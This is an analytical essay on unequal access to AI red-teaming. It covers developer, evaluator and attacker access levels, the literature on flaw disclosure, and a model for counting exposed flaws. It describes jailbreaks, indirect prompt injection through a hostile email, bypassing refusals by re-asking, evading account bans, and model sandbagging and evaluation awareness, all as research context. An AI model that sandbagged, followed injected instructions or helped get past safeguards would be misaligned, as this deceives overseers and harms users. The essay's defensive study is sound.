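# Unequal access to AI red-teaming: what attackers, developers and outside defenders may test

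## Who tests AI models and what access they have

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or system to find its weaknesses before someone exploits them. In AI the target is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, or a product that a company has built on one. Developers red-team their own models before and after release. Many other people also have reasons to test these models, but their access varies widely. A developer's employee may work with the model's internals, while a university researcher may have only the chat window that any customer has. Criminals attack the same models without permission. The dispute over unequal access is about whether these differences leave defenders worse equipped than attackers.

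CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming to a bank hiring a team to break into its vault. If the team succeeds, the bank has found a weakness. If it fails, the bank has some evidence that its defences work, but how much depends on what the team was allowed to try. A bank worried about cat burglars will give the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about someone persuading a clerk to open the vault will provide personnel files. A team with only lockpicks cannot test whether the clerk can be persuaded. Similarly, an AI test in which nothing broke means little unless one knows what access the testers had.

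### How developers protect a hosted model

The strongest models are closed. Their developers keep the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model) on their own servers, and customers use the models through a chat product or an API, a programming interface. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Hosting a model lets its developer screen each request with safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop harmful use.

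Some of that protection comes from training the model to refuse certain requests. Separate filter programs, which developers often call classifiers, check the user's input and the model's output and can block either. Developers also monitor what a customer does over many requests and can close the account if they see a pattern of misuse.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a safeguard that has a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics in areas like cybersecurity. Anthropic tuned this safeguard conservatively and concedes that it sometimes catches harmless requests. It triggers in under 5% of sessions on average. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a 30-day data retention period intended to catch novel attacks, new jailbreaks, and abuse spread over several requests.

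A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across most or all requests in a forbidden area, so a person who has one needs little further skill. Developers use several layers of safeguards because any one may fail. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

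### The parties

Attackers want to make a model produce forbidden output or to turn someone's AI product against its owner. They are also testers in a sense, because they learn something from every failed attempt. Insiders are staff or contractors with privileged access through the developer, and malicious insiders abuse that access.

An outside tester is anyone who tests a model without working for its developer, though some have a contract with the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists several such testers, including METR, which measures how far AI can carry out substantial tasks; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals; and Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity. Governments have also set up institutes to test models.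 The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with developers, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025. Independent researchers, who work in universities or on their own, have no agreement with the developer.

Companies that build on a model are another group with reason to test it. CSET describes an office assistant that can read and send a firm's email and open its private data. An attacker sends the firm a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and emails the firm's private data back. The firm bears that loss, so it has a strong reason to test for the weakness first. Security teams protect networks and software, and for them a capable model is both a tool and something to test. "Defender" means anyone trying to prevent harm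 from a model or an attack, including outside testers, these companies and security teams.

For a closed model the usual position is roughly as follows, though individual contracts vary a good deal.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The public product's outputs (with an open-weight model, everything) | Their prompts and accounts (with an open-weight model, the model itself) | Anything; they have signed nothing that they mean to keep |
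| Insiders | Depends on the job: up to weights, training data and filter settings | Depends on the job: up to the model and its safeguards | What the developer clears |
| Contracted evaluators | Pre-release versions, some without safeguards; sometimes the model's written reasoning and internal test results | Prompts and test tools; sometimes whether the filters are on | Findings, after the developer's review and any redactions |
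| Government institutes | Much the same, plus in some cases how the safeguards work | Much the same | Summary findings |
| Independent researchers | The public product's outputs | Their prompts | What they find, at some risk to their accounts |
| Companies that build on the model | Outputs, and their own instructions, data and logs | Their own instructions, tools and permissions; sometimes a customised version of the model | Findings about their own product |
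| Security teams | The public product's outputs; after vetting, those of a less restricted version | Prompts and tools | Flaws in software, normally once its maker has had time to fix them |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public products and public information. Assessors get deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer has a large say in timing, scope and publication.

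The publication column matters because a finding that stays private does little for other defenders. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which prints extracts from its contracts, evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, submit publications for written approval, and must treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. The nonprofit lab Transluce reports in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it cannot publish anything about internal-only models. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up rival developers. Some secrecy clearly has a safety reason, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)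 gives two grounds for it, that the information could help malicious actors and that it is commercially sensitive.

### Depth of access

Testers use three terms for their level of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only its outputs. With grey-box access, they can see or adjust some of its internals, such as the probability it gave each word, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. White-box access is full access to the internals, including the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter the result).

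Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that depth alone is a poor measure of access, since a tester also needs information about the model and time to use it. They combine depth, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
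|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: pre-release versions, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning without filters, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves |
| Information | Standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in its training data, a list of safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | Methods behind the internal tests, tool configurations | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
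| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to provide "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The authors match AL1 to the Code's standard of "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. This match is their own interpretation, and they relied on public information about what developers provide.

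AL1 is the lowest level, but it gives testers much more access than the public or an independent researcher gets with an ordinary account. It includes a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals that evaluators use to measure what the model can do. AL1 still counts as black-box access because the tester sees only outputs.

AL1 lets testers find out whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it. When the public product refuses to help with a dangerous task, the tester learns that the safeguards held, but not whether the model could have helped. Asking the helpful-only version the same question shows whether the model has the ability. OpenAI had biology experts do this for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the answers would help a novice.

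At AL2 a tester can learn what the model does after further training. Fine-tuning on the right examples may bring out an ability that none of the tester's prompts revealed. Word probabilities help the tester measure how likely a rare answer is. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5%, of seeing it, while attackers who together send a million requests would see it about 100 times. A tester with the word probabilities can multiply them along that answer to get the one-in-10,000 figure directly, but only for wordings the tester has thought to check.

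With AL3 access, testers have a way to detect sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose, even if its words show no sign of it. Written reasoning, available from AL1, exposes sandbagging only when the model writes the plan down. With activations, a tester can train a probe, a small detector that looks for the internal pattern associated with holding back. Apollo Research (2026) counts evaluation awareness among the challenges for frontier testing. This is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it could allow the model to sandbag. Charnock and colleagues say only that probes "may help", which seems right. The evidence comes from open models because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed one.

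More of one resource does not make up for a lack of another. Even a tester who holds the whole training dataset will find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants during training, by querying the model. Extensive internal reports are of little use to a team with only a few days to read them. The labels for access levels are also not yet used consistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 but place the model's raw written reasoning and its standing instructions at AL2, so two evaluators who both report "AL1 access" may have had quite different access.

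Deeper access to a model does not reveal every weakness. For example, an email assistant can send out a firm's data because of how the firm connected it to its inbox and files. An evaluator with full access to the model's internals but no view of that setup could miss the problem, while the firm could find it with black-box access by spending an afternoon sending itself unusual emails.

### Testing a model and using it for defence

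Debates about access often merge two questions: who may test a model for weaknesses, and who may use its dangerous abilities for defence.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show the difference because they are the same model in two configurations, according to Anthropic's system card for the June 2026 release. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, under which defenders use the models to secure critical software. A researcher testing whether someone can trick Fable 5 into writing an attack program needs Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and permission to attack them. She could use Mythos 5 to learn what the safeguards are holding back, but not to test whether they work. A team that looks after a hospital's software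 and wants to find the holes before a criminal does needs Mythos 5 or something like it, because Fable 5's safeguards would get in the way.

Developers mostly use staged access, which means giving a model or ability to vetted groups first and to wider groups later. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-class model because it believed no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

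The same restriction can affect both researchers who test safeguards and engineers who defend software, because a safeguard responds to a request with little information about its purpose. A request for working attack code against a known flaw looks the same whether it comes from a criminal, a researcher checking the filter, or an engineer confirming that a patch works. A filter strict enough to block the criminal will also block the engineer, and monitoring that suspends accounts for repeated jailbreak attempts will suspend the researcher.

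Evaluators and security teams also both want some version of a model without refusals, evaluators to measure what it can do and security teams to use it in their defensive work. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that a dishonest evaluator could use such a "helpful-only" model to help with a cyberattack. A developer worried about the spread of these abilities therefore has a reason to limit access for both testing and defense.

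Identity checks are the usual way around this. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks security customers for identification and details of their professional use, and admits that this will not stop all misuse. Such checks help the engineer but do not obviously help the researcher. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* lists security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research among the approved uses in an earlier OpenAI scheme, but does not list attacking OpenAI's own safeguards.

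## Why restricting testing to one party can favour attackers

People who want outsiders to have more freedom to attack AI models usually borrow an argument from software security, where the dispute is decades old. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers ignore the rules that keep other people from testing.
2. Any single team, including the developer's own, misses some flaws.
3. Different testers find different flaws.
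4. When an honest tester reports a flaw, the developer fixes it.
5. Therefore, excluding honest testers barely reduces what attackers find. It mainly reduces the number of flaws that developers fix.

A flaw here means any weakness that an attacker could use, such as a jailbreak, a gap in a filter, or an email assistant's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a message. The argument covers only who should have access to test for flaws, not whether, for example, a hospital's security team should have a model that writes attack code.

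### How far the premises hold

Attackers ignore rules, but they cannot ignore every restriction. A ban on jailbreaking in a developer's terms of service will not stop a criminal, who can open another account under another name, but it may well stop a university researcher, who works under her own name and wants to keep her account. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers stops both of them. The argument that restrictions favour attackers therefore best supports letting outside defenders attack the product that the public can already use. It gives much weaker support for granting them white-box access, since most attackers do not have that either.

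There is strong support for the claim that any one team misses flaws. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) gives the standard explanation. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. After a million hours they should have found the bugs that show up more often than once in a million hours, and the rarer ones remain. A large system has so many rare bugs that the chance of a failure on the next test falls slowly, roughly as K/t, where t is the testing time so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing time therefore roughly halves the failure rate, but no amount of testing brings it to zero. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) gives the example of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, in which people kept finding security flaws that dated from the original code and had survived audits by the OpenSSH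 team.

Anderson also notes, as experienced testers know well, that after one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second person will quickly find several more bugs, because people have different skills and try different things. This supports the claim that different testers find different flaws, but it also complicates the overall argument. If honest testers seldom find the same flaws as each other, attackers may seldom find those flaws either, in which case many of the flaws that honest testers report would never have done any harm.

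The premise about repair is the weakest of the four. Anderson cites a study of IBM mainframes in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time someone reported them. His own team gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine arguing internally about which department was to blame. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) lists a flaw that Microsoft took 758 days to patch after the first report. AI developers may do better or worse than this, so the argument needs evidence that they do better.

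### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much depends on repair. It is only an illustration, and the inputs are invented. Suppose a system has N flaws, and let

- a be the chance that attackers find any given flaw by themselves;
- D be the share of flaws that defenders find;
- f be the share of those that the developer fixes in time;
- k be the share of found but unfixed flaws that leak to attackers who had missed them.

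The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is then

**Exposed flaws = N[a(1 − Df) + k(1 − a)D(1 − f)]**

The first term covers flaws that attackers find themselves. Each stays open unless defenders also find it and the developer fixes it, which happens with probability Df. The second term covers flaws that attackers missed but learn about from the defenders' side, for example through a stolen report or early publication.

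Suppose a system has 100 flaws and attackers find 20 of them (a = 0.2). One in-house team finds 30% of all the flaws, the developer fixes 90% of those, and nothing leaks. That leaves 100 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.27) = 14.6 exposed flaws, meaning unfixed flaws that attackers know about. If ten independent outside groups also test the system and each finds 10% of the flaws, the chance that all eleven teams miss a given flaw is 0.7 × 0.9^10, or about 0.244, so together they find 75.6%. If the developer still fixes 90% of the flaws found, the number exposed falls to about 7.0, even if a tenth of those found but not fixed leak to attackers.

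| Case | D | f | k | Exposed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No honest testing | 0 | – | – | 20.0 |
| One team, fast repair, no leaks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Team and ten groups, fast repair, few leaks | 0.756 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| Team and ten groups, fast repair, frequent leaks | 0.756 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| One team, slow repair, no leaks | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 19.4 |
| Team and ten groups, slow repair, few leaks | 0.756 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.9 |
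| Team and ten groups, slow repair, frequent leaks | 0.756 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 45.7 |

The result reverses when repair is slow. If the developer fixes only a tenth of the flaws it hears about and half of the rest leak, the wide group leaves 45.7 flaws exposed, against 19.4 for a single team that leaks nothing. That is more than twice as many as with no honest testers at all. Slow repair does more harm than frequent leaks. Frequent leaks with fast repair leave 9.4 flaws exposed, while few leaks with slow repair leave 23.9.

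One more discovery by an honest tester reduces exposure only when af > k(1 − a)(1 − f). The left side is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw and the developer fixes it. The right side is the chance that attackers would have missed it, the developer fails to fix it, and it leaks. With a = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the developer has to fix more than 29% of what testers report. With k = 0.5, it has to fix more than 67%. These thresholds don't depend on the number of testers, so adding testers reduces exposure if the developer fixes more than the required share and increases it if the developer fixes less.

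The calculation favours wide testing by holding f at 0.9 even when the number of reports more than doubles. Suppose the developer's engineers can fix no more than the 27 flaws they fix in the one-team case. The ten outside groups then raise the number of known flaws to about 76 without raising the number fixed, and with k = 0.1 the number of exposed flaws rises from 14.6 to 18.5. The developer could offset some of this increase if it can tell which flaws attackers are most likely to find, because a longer list would let it choose more of those flaws to fix.

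It also matters whether any exposed flaws remain, because an attacker may need only one, particularly if it is a universal jailbreak. Cutting the number from 14.6 to 7.0 still leaves flaws to exploit. Anderson gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them after about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, and so has roughly a one in a thousand chance of having found the attacker's. If AI models have a great many rare flaws, as seems likely for systems that accept any text, no realistic number of testers will find them all. Halving the exposed flaws still roughly doubles how long an attacker has to search, which gives account monitoring more time to detect the attacker.

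### When testers think alike

The formula treats everyone's discoveries as independent. In practice people copy each other's methods, and the effect depends on who resembles whom.

If the ten outside groups all use the same approach and find the same 10% of flaws, they add no more than one group would. D is then only 0.37, and about 13.6 flaws stay exposed instead of 7.0. If the in-house team has already found all of that 10%, the outside groups add only the risk of leaks, and 14.8 flaws stay exposed, slightly more than with the in-house team alone.

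Similarity between testers and attackers has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a single team finds 30 flaws and attackers find 20. If the attackers' 20 are all among the team's 30, fixing 90% of them leaves only 2 exposed. If the two sets do not overlap, all 20 stay exposed. So a developer should want outside testers who work differently from its own staff and much as attackers do.

These two wishes can conflict, because whatever makes a flaw easy for attackers to find tends to make it easy for everyone else too. Ozment gives several reasons why separate people find the same flaw. They use similar tools, and the part of a product that matters for security may be small. When someone discovers a new type of flaw, others look for more examples of it, and a newly released product has obvious flaws that many users will find. Most of this probably applies to jailbreaks too, since anyone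 can take a trick that works on one chatbot and try it on others.

### Equal difficulty and unequal difficulty

Software engineers argued for years over whether publishing a program's source code makes it safer. Supporters said that more people would find and fix the bugs, and opponents said that attackers would read the code too. Anderson argued that, under ideal conditions, publishing the code makes no difference to the program's safety.

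Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If testers have the code but attackers don't, the failure rate that attackers encounter falls from K/t to K/(λt), which helps the defence. But if testers also lack the code, their testing is only 1/λ as effective. They leave more bugs behind, but each is λ times harder for attackers to find, so the two effects cancel and open and closed systems are equally secure.

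Ablon and Bogart's (2017) RAND Corporation study of software flaws, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, fits this reasonably well. They estimated that a flaw stays secret after its first discovery for 6.5 years in open-source programs and 6.9 years in closed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with a sample of only 127, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

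In Anderson's model, the effects of harder testing cancel out only if both sides face the same difficulty. Usage rules for AI models slow down only the people who obey them. If the rules slow honest testing by Anderson's factor λ but don't slow attackers, effective testing falls from t to t/λ, and the failure rate available to attackers rises from K/t to λK/t. For example, making honest testing ten times slower lets attackers find working flaws ten times as often. This is the simplest mathematical case against restriction, and it extends Anderson's argument, which did not cover rules that bind only one side.

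Developers can reply that they have a λ in their own favour, because their staff work with the model's internals while attackers see only outputs. An hour of in-house testing may therefore be worth many hours of an attacker's. Anderson considers a similar case at a software company, where dozens of employees test with the source code and then tens of thousands of outside users try the product without it. Even if the code makes an employee 100 times as effective, he expects the outsiders' total effort to overtake the employees' fairly quickly. Fifty such employees are worth 5,000 outsiders. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will attract far more than 5,000 people who try to break it, and the developer hears from the honest ones only if they have a safe way to report. Most of those people are dabblers, however, and Anderson counts an hour of random poking the same as any other hour.

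He also doubts that opening a model to everyone would lead volunteers to test the parts defenders most need tested. Testing is boring, and people mostly fix what annoys them, so a dull but important component may get little attention from the public and a great deal from a hostile government.

### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Rescorla put a harder question to the people who look for flaws, which was whether their work helps at all. Suppose an honest tester finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they go after every computer whose owner has not yet installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is some probability p_r that an attacker will find the flaw later. The attacker then uses it secretly for a while, at a cost C_priv, until it becomes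 public and causes C_pub as well. Reporting lowers the expected damage only if

**p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub**

If public attacks do four times as much damage as secret ones, p_r has to be above 80%. Rescorla says he chose assumptions that favour reporting wherever he could, for instance by treating everyone who might rediscover the flaw as an attacker.

Even if attackers are certain to find every flaw eventually, later damage is better than damage now. Rescorla discounts future costs at 3% to 12% a year, which reduces the cost of not reporting a flaw to 89% of its face value at the lowest rate and 66% at the highest. Reporting is then worthwhile only if secret attacks would cost at least an eighth as much as public ones at the 3% rate, or about half as much at the 12% rate.

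The value of p_r depends on how many flaws there are. Two testers will often find the same flaw if the supply is small enough to use up, but hardly ever if it is practically endless. Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws and could not rule out that people were finding them at a constant rate, which would mean the supply was not running down. Under assumptions that favoured depletion, he estimated that half the flaws would be found within 2.5 years, though elsewhere he used a figure of about 3.5 years.

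Ozment replied with cleaner data from a single operating system, OpenBSD 2.2. Two of the statistical models he tried fitted the data and pointed to a shrinking supply of undiscovered flaws. A larger follow-up study also found a decline, though it began later and was slower than he had first thought. He also checked Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited outside finders for 182 flaws. Of these, 14 (7.7%) had each been reported independently by two or three people before the patch came out. He regards this as an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited every later report.

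Rescorla's critics thought that honest testers and attackers would often both find even hard flaws. In the mailing-list thread *AV/FW Adoption Sudies*, Rescorla (2004) said there was no good reason to believe that attackers already know the average flaw an honest tester finds. His correspondent asked him to imagine 100 honest testers and 100 attackers looking for a flaw that each person has a 0.5% chance of finding. Each group then has a 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, chance of finding it. In another thread, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, named after his paper, Rescorla (2004) accepted that the rate of independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

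Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw, and got quite different answers. Ablon and Bogart had data on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from a group that develops them for customers. They found that in a typical year other people discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the underlying flaws. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the 14 years the data covered.

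In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined the bug records of several products and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the serious flaws. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system, but OpenSSL, a library of encryption code, had only 2 duplicates among 57 flaws. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which removed some duplicates that software had generated automatically and added bug records that had since become accessible. The changes lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

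The gap is wider than it looks, because Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the flaw became public, and the time between the first report and publication is often short. More than 60% of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first discovery.

The most likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Anyone may report a bug in Chrome, including an obvious one. A firm that sells exploits wants flaws that will stay secret, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such firms look for different flaws than public bug hunters do and use different methods. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws than people find by reading code. Neither study measures how often an attacker will find a flaw that an honest tester has already found, which is the rate that matters in Rescorla's inequality.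 Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study, whose data show how often secret flaws become public, not how often a hostile government finds them and keeps them secret.

The rates still give a rough idea of how many reported flaws a developer must fix for testing to help. Suppose they replace *a* in the illustrative calculation, and a tenth of the unfixed flaws leak. At RAND's 5.76%, another honest discovery does good only if the developer fixes more than 62% of the flaws reported to it. The threshold is 41% at a rate of 12.7%, and 26% at Android's 21.9%. Testing can therefore be worthwhile even when the rediscovery rate is low, but only if the developer fixes enough of the reported flaws.

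How quickly attackers find a flaw in an AI model on their own probably depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Anyone with an account could find a jailbreak that consists of a few sentences of ordinary English, and many people are looking for one, so attackers would probably find it before long even without a report. A backdoor that someone planted during training could go unnoticed for years, and a careless report about it might give attackers something they would never have found themselves.

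### What attackers learn from each attempt

Whether to let people test is a different question from how much to tell them about the defences. A tester with deep access may see filter thresholds or monitoring rules that an attacker would want. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) asks how two clichés about such information can both be right. Computer security people say that there is no security through obscurity, while military people say that loose lips sink ships.

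Swire argues that secrecy is most useful when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each, and cannot easily tell one another what they learned. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a security blogger's review of Swire's draft, calls the approach semi-mathematical because Swire rates the factors as high or low without putting numbers on them. Secrecy helps a great deal with surveillance, since people who do not know that someone is listening learn nothing about how to avoid it. It helps little with a program on sale to millions, because attackers can test their own copies as often as they like and post the results.

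A public chatbot is closer to the program than to the wiretap. Each attempt gets an answer within seconds, an attacker can make thousands of attempts, and working jailbreaks spread online, so keeping the chatbot's responses to hostile prompts secret protects very little. Secrecy about account monitoring is more useful, because an attacker whose account is closed after 200 requests does not know which request led to the closure, and he loses another account each time he tries to find out. By Swire's reasoning, a developer could let outsiders attack the product freely and still have a good reason to keep its monitoring rules secret.

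### Why AI flaws may be harder to repair

Most of this reasoning comes from ordinary software, where "the developer fixes it" has a clear meaning. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned how far it applies to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They discuss whether to publish AI research, which is a broader question than whether to report a flaw in one system, but their considerations are close to the terms of the calculation above. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

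When software has a flaw, a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines, and the vendor can send the correction to everyone. Many harms from AI have no equivalent fix. If a model can write persuasive lies, the weakness is partly in the people who read them, and a software update can't correct that. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers should not assume, as security researchers often do, that disclosure favours the defence.

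Jailbreak fixes are easier to distribute than most software patches if the model is hosted. Rescorla attributes much of the harm from reporting flaws to owners who are slow to install the fix, but a developer that changes a filter on its own servers protects every customer at once. With open-weight models, the problem is worse than the one Rescorla describes, because people can keep running the old copy for as long as they like.

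Finding an effective repair is harder. The developer can seldom fix a jailbreak by correcting a faulty line of code. It can train the model on examples of the attack or adjust a filter, but it can't be sure that the change also covers versions nobody has tried. If the change blocks only the exact wording in the report, an attacker can rephrase the request. The developer will count that flaw as fixed, even though f in the calculation is close to zero. A good repair can also do more than the calculation allows for, if one report leads the developer to a weakness behind dozens of jailbreaks and the repair stops them all.

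The way researchers judge each other's work may make good defences scarcer. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) points out that an attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and data sets, and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model less useful. For example, attacks that reconstruct a model's training data are often strongest when the model learns from a single example at a time, but a defence must be shown to work in more realistic settings. Demonstrating an attack also often takes fewer resources than building a defence, which may involve redesigning a product that is already on sale.

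Zhang then counted the papers cited in 16 large reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Across the 15 other surveys for which he could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1. These counts are weaker evidence than the reasoning behind them. Some of the reviews are about a particular type of attack and so cite papers on it; in one, attacks outnumber defences by 34 to 1. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so the published record understates the amount of defensive work. At several leading machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, defence papers are in the majority.

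If Zhang is right about the incentives, opening models to more outside testers will increase reports faster than repairs, and some of those reports will describe attacks that work only under laboratory conditions. The developer's staff must read each report, decide whether it matters, and find a change that stops the attack without blocking ordinary users. A developer that invites ten more groups to test its model but hires nobody to handle their findings could end up with more flaws exposed than before.

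## What attackers and insiders can do that outside testers cannot

The case for outside testing depends on the assumptions that rules do little to stop attackers and that developers miss flaws in their own models. Both are partly true. Attackers can do things that honest testers cannot, but they have much less to work with than a developer's staff. Even those staff, who have almost everything a tester could want, miss flaws.

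### Accounts and anonymity

An attacker whose account is closed can buy another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an account costs $20 and survives 200 hostile requests. A search that takes 5,000 requests then uses 25 accounts and costs $500. If each account also needs a forged identity at $500, the same search costs $13,000, which would deter a casual attacker but probably not a ransomware gang. A university researcher who is banned can't buy a replacement account without breaking the terms she agreed to.

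Unlike researchers, attackers also don't have to publish their methods, show that their results hold up, or put their names to the work. They only need a jailbreak to work until they finish the job, and they gain by keeping it secret because the developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about.

In some attacks there isn't even an account to ban. Prompt injection means inserting instructions into text that a model reads. In the indirect kind, the text comes from a third party, as in the earlier example of the office assistant that reads a hostile email. The assistant runs on the victim's account, and the attacker only has to get it to read a message or web page. Closing the attacker's own account, if he has one, doesn't prevent this.

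### Practising on open-weight models

Attackers can also practise unobserved by running an open-weight model on their own computers. They need no account that could be banned, and the developer sees none of their requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once the weights are public, the main protection left is the model's training to refuse, which people who have the weights can often undo easily.

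Many open-weight models refuse little to begin with. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe a test that their company, Scale AI, ran in September 2026. People wrote 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, covering eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale gave the prompts to six models, and another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

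These percentages probably understate what a determined attacker can get from either kind of model. Each prompt was a single message, whereas an attacker can continue the conversation, try again or, with an open-weight model, remove the refusals first. The judge did not check whether the attack code worked. Scale sells red-teaming, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, though that interest would not obviously favour closed models over open ones.

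The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, which included offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. AISI met occasional refusals from another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, but got past them by asking again a few times.

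How much this helps attackers depends on how capable the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but attackers have no reason to use only American models.

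The lag seems to be longer in hacking than in general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the hacking lag at six to seven months. Epoch AI had earlier found that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January. In July AISI estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

Specific skills can lag further than these averages suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts,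 and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

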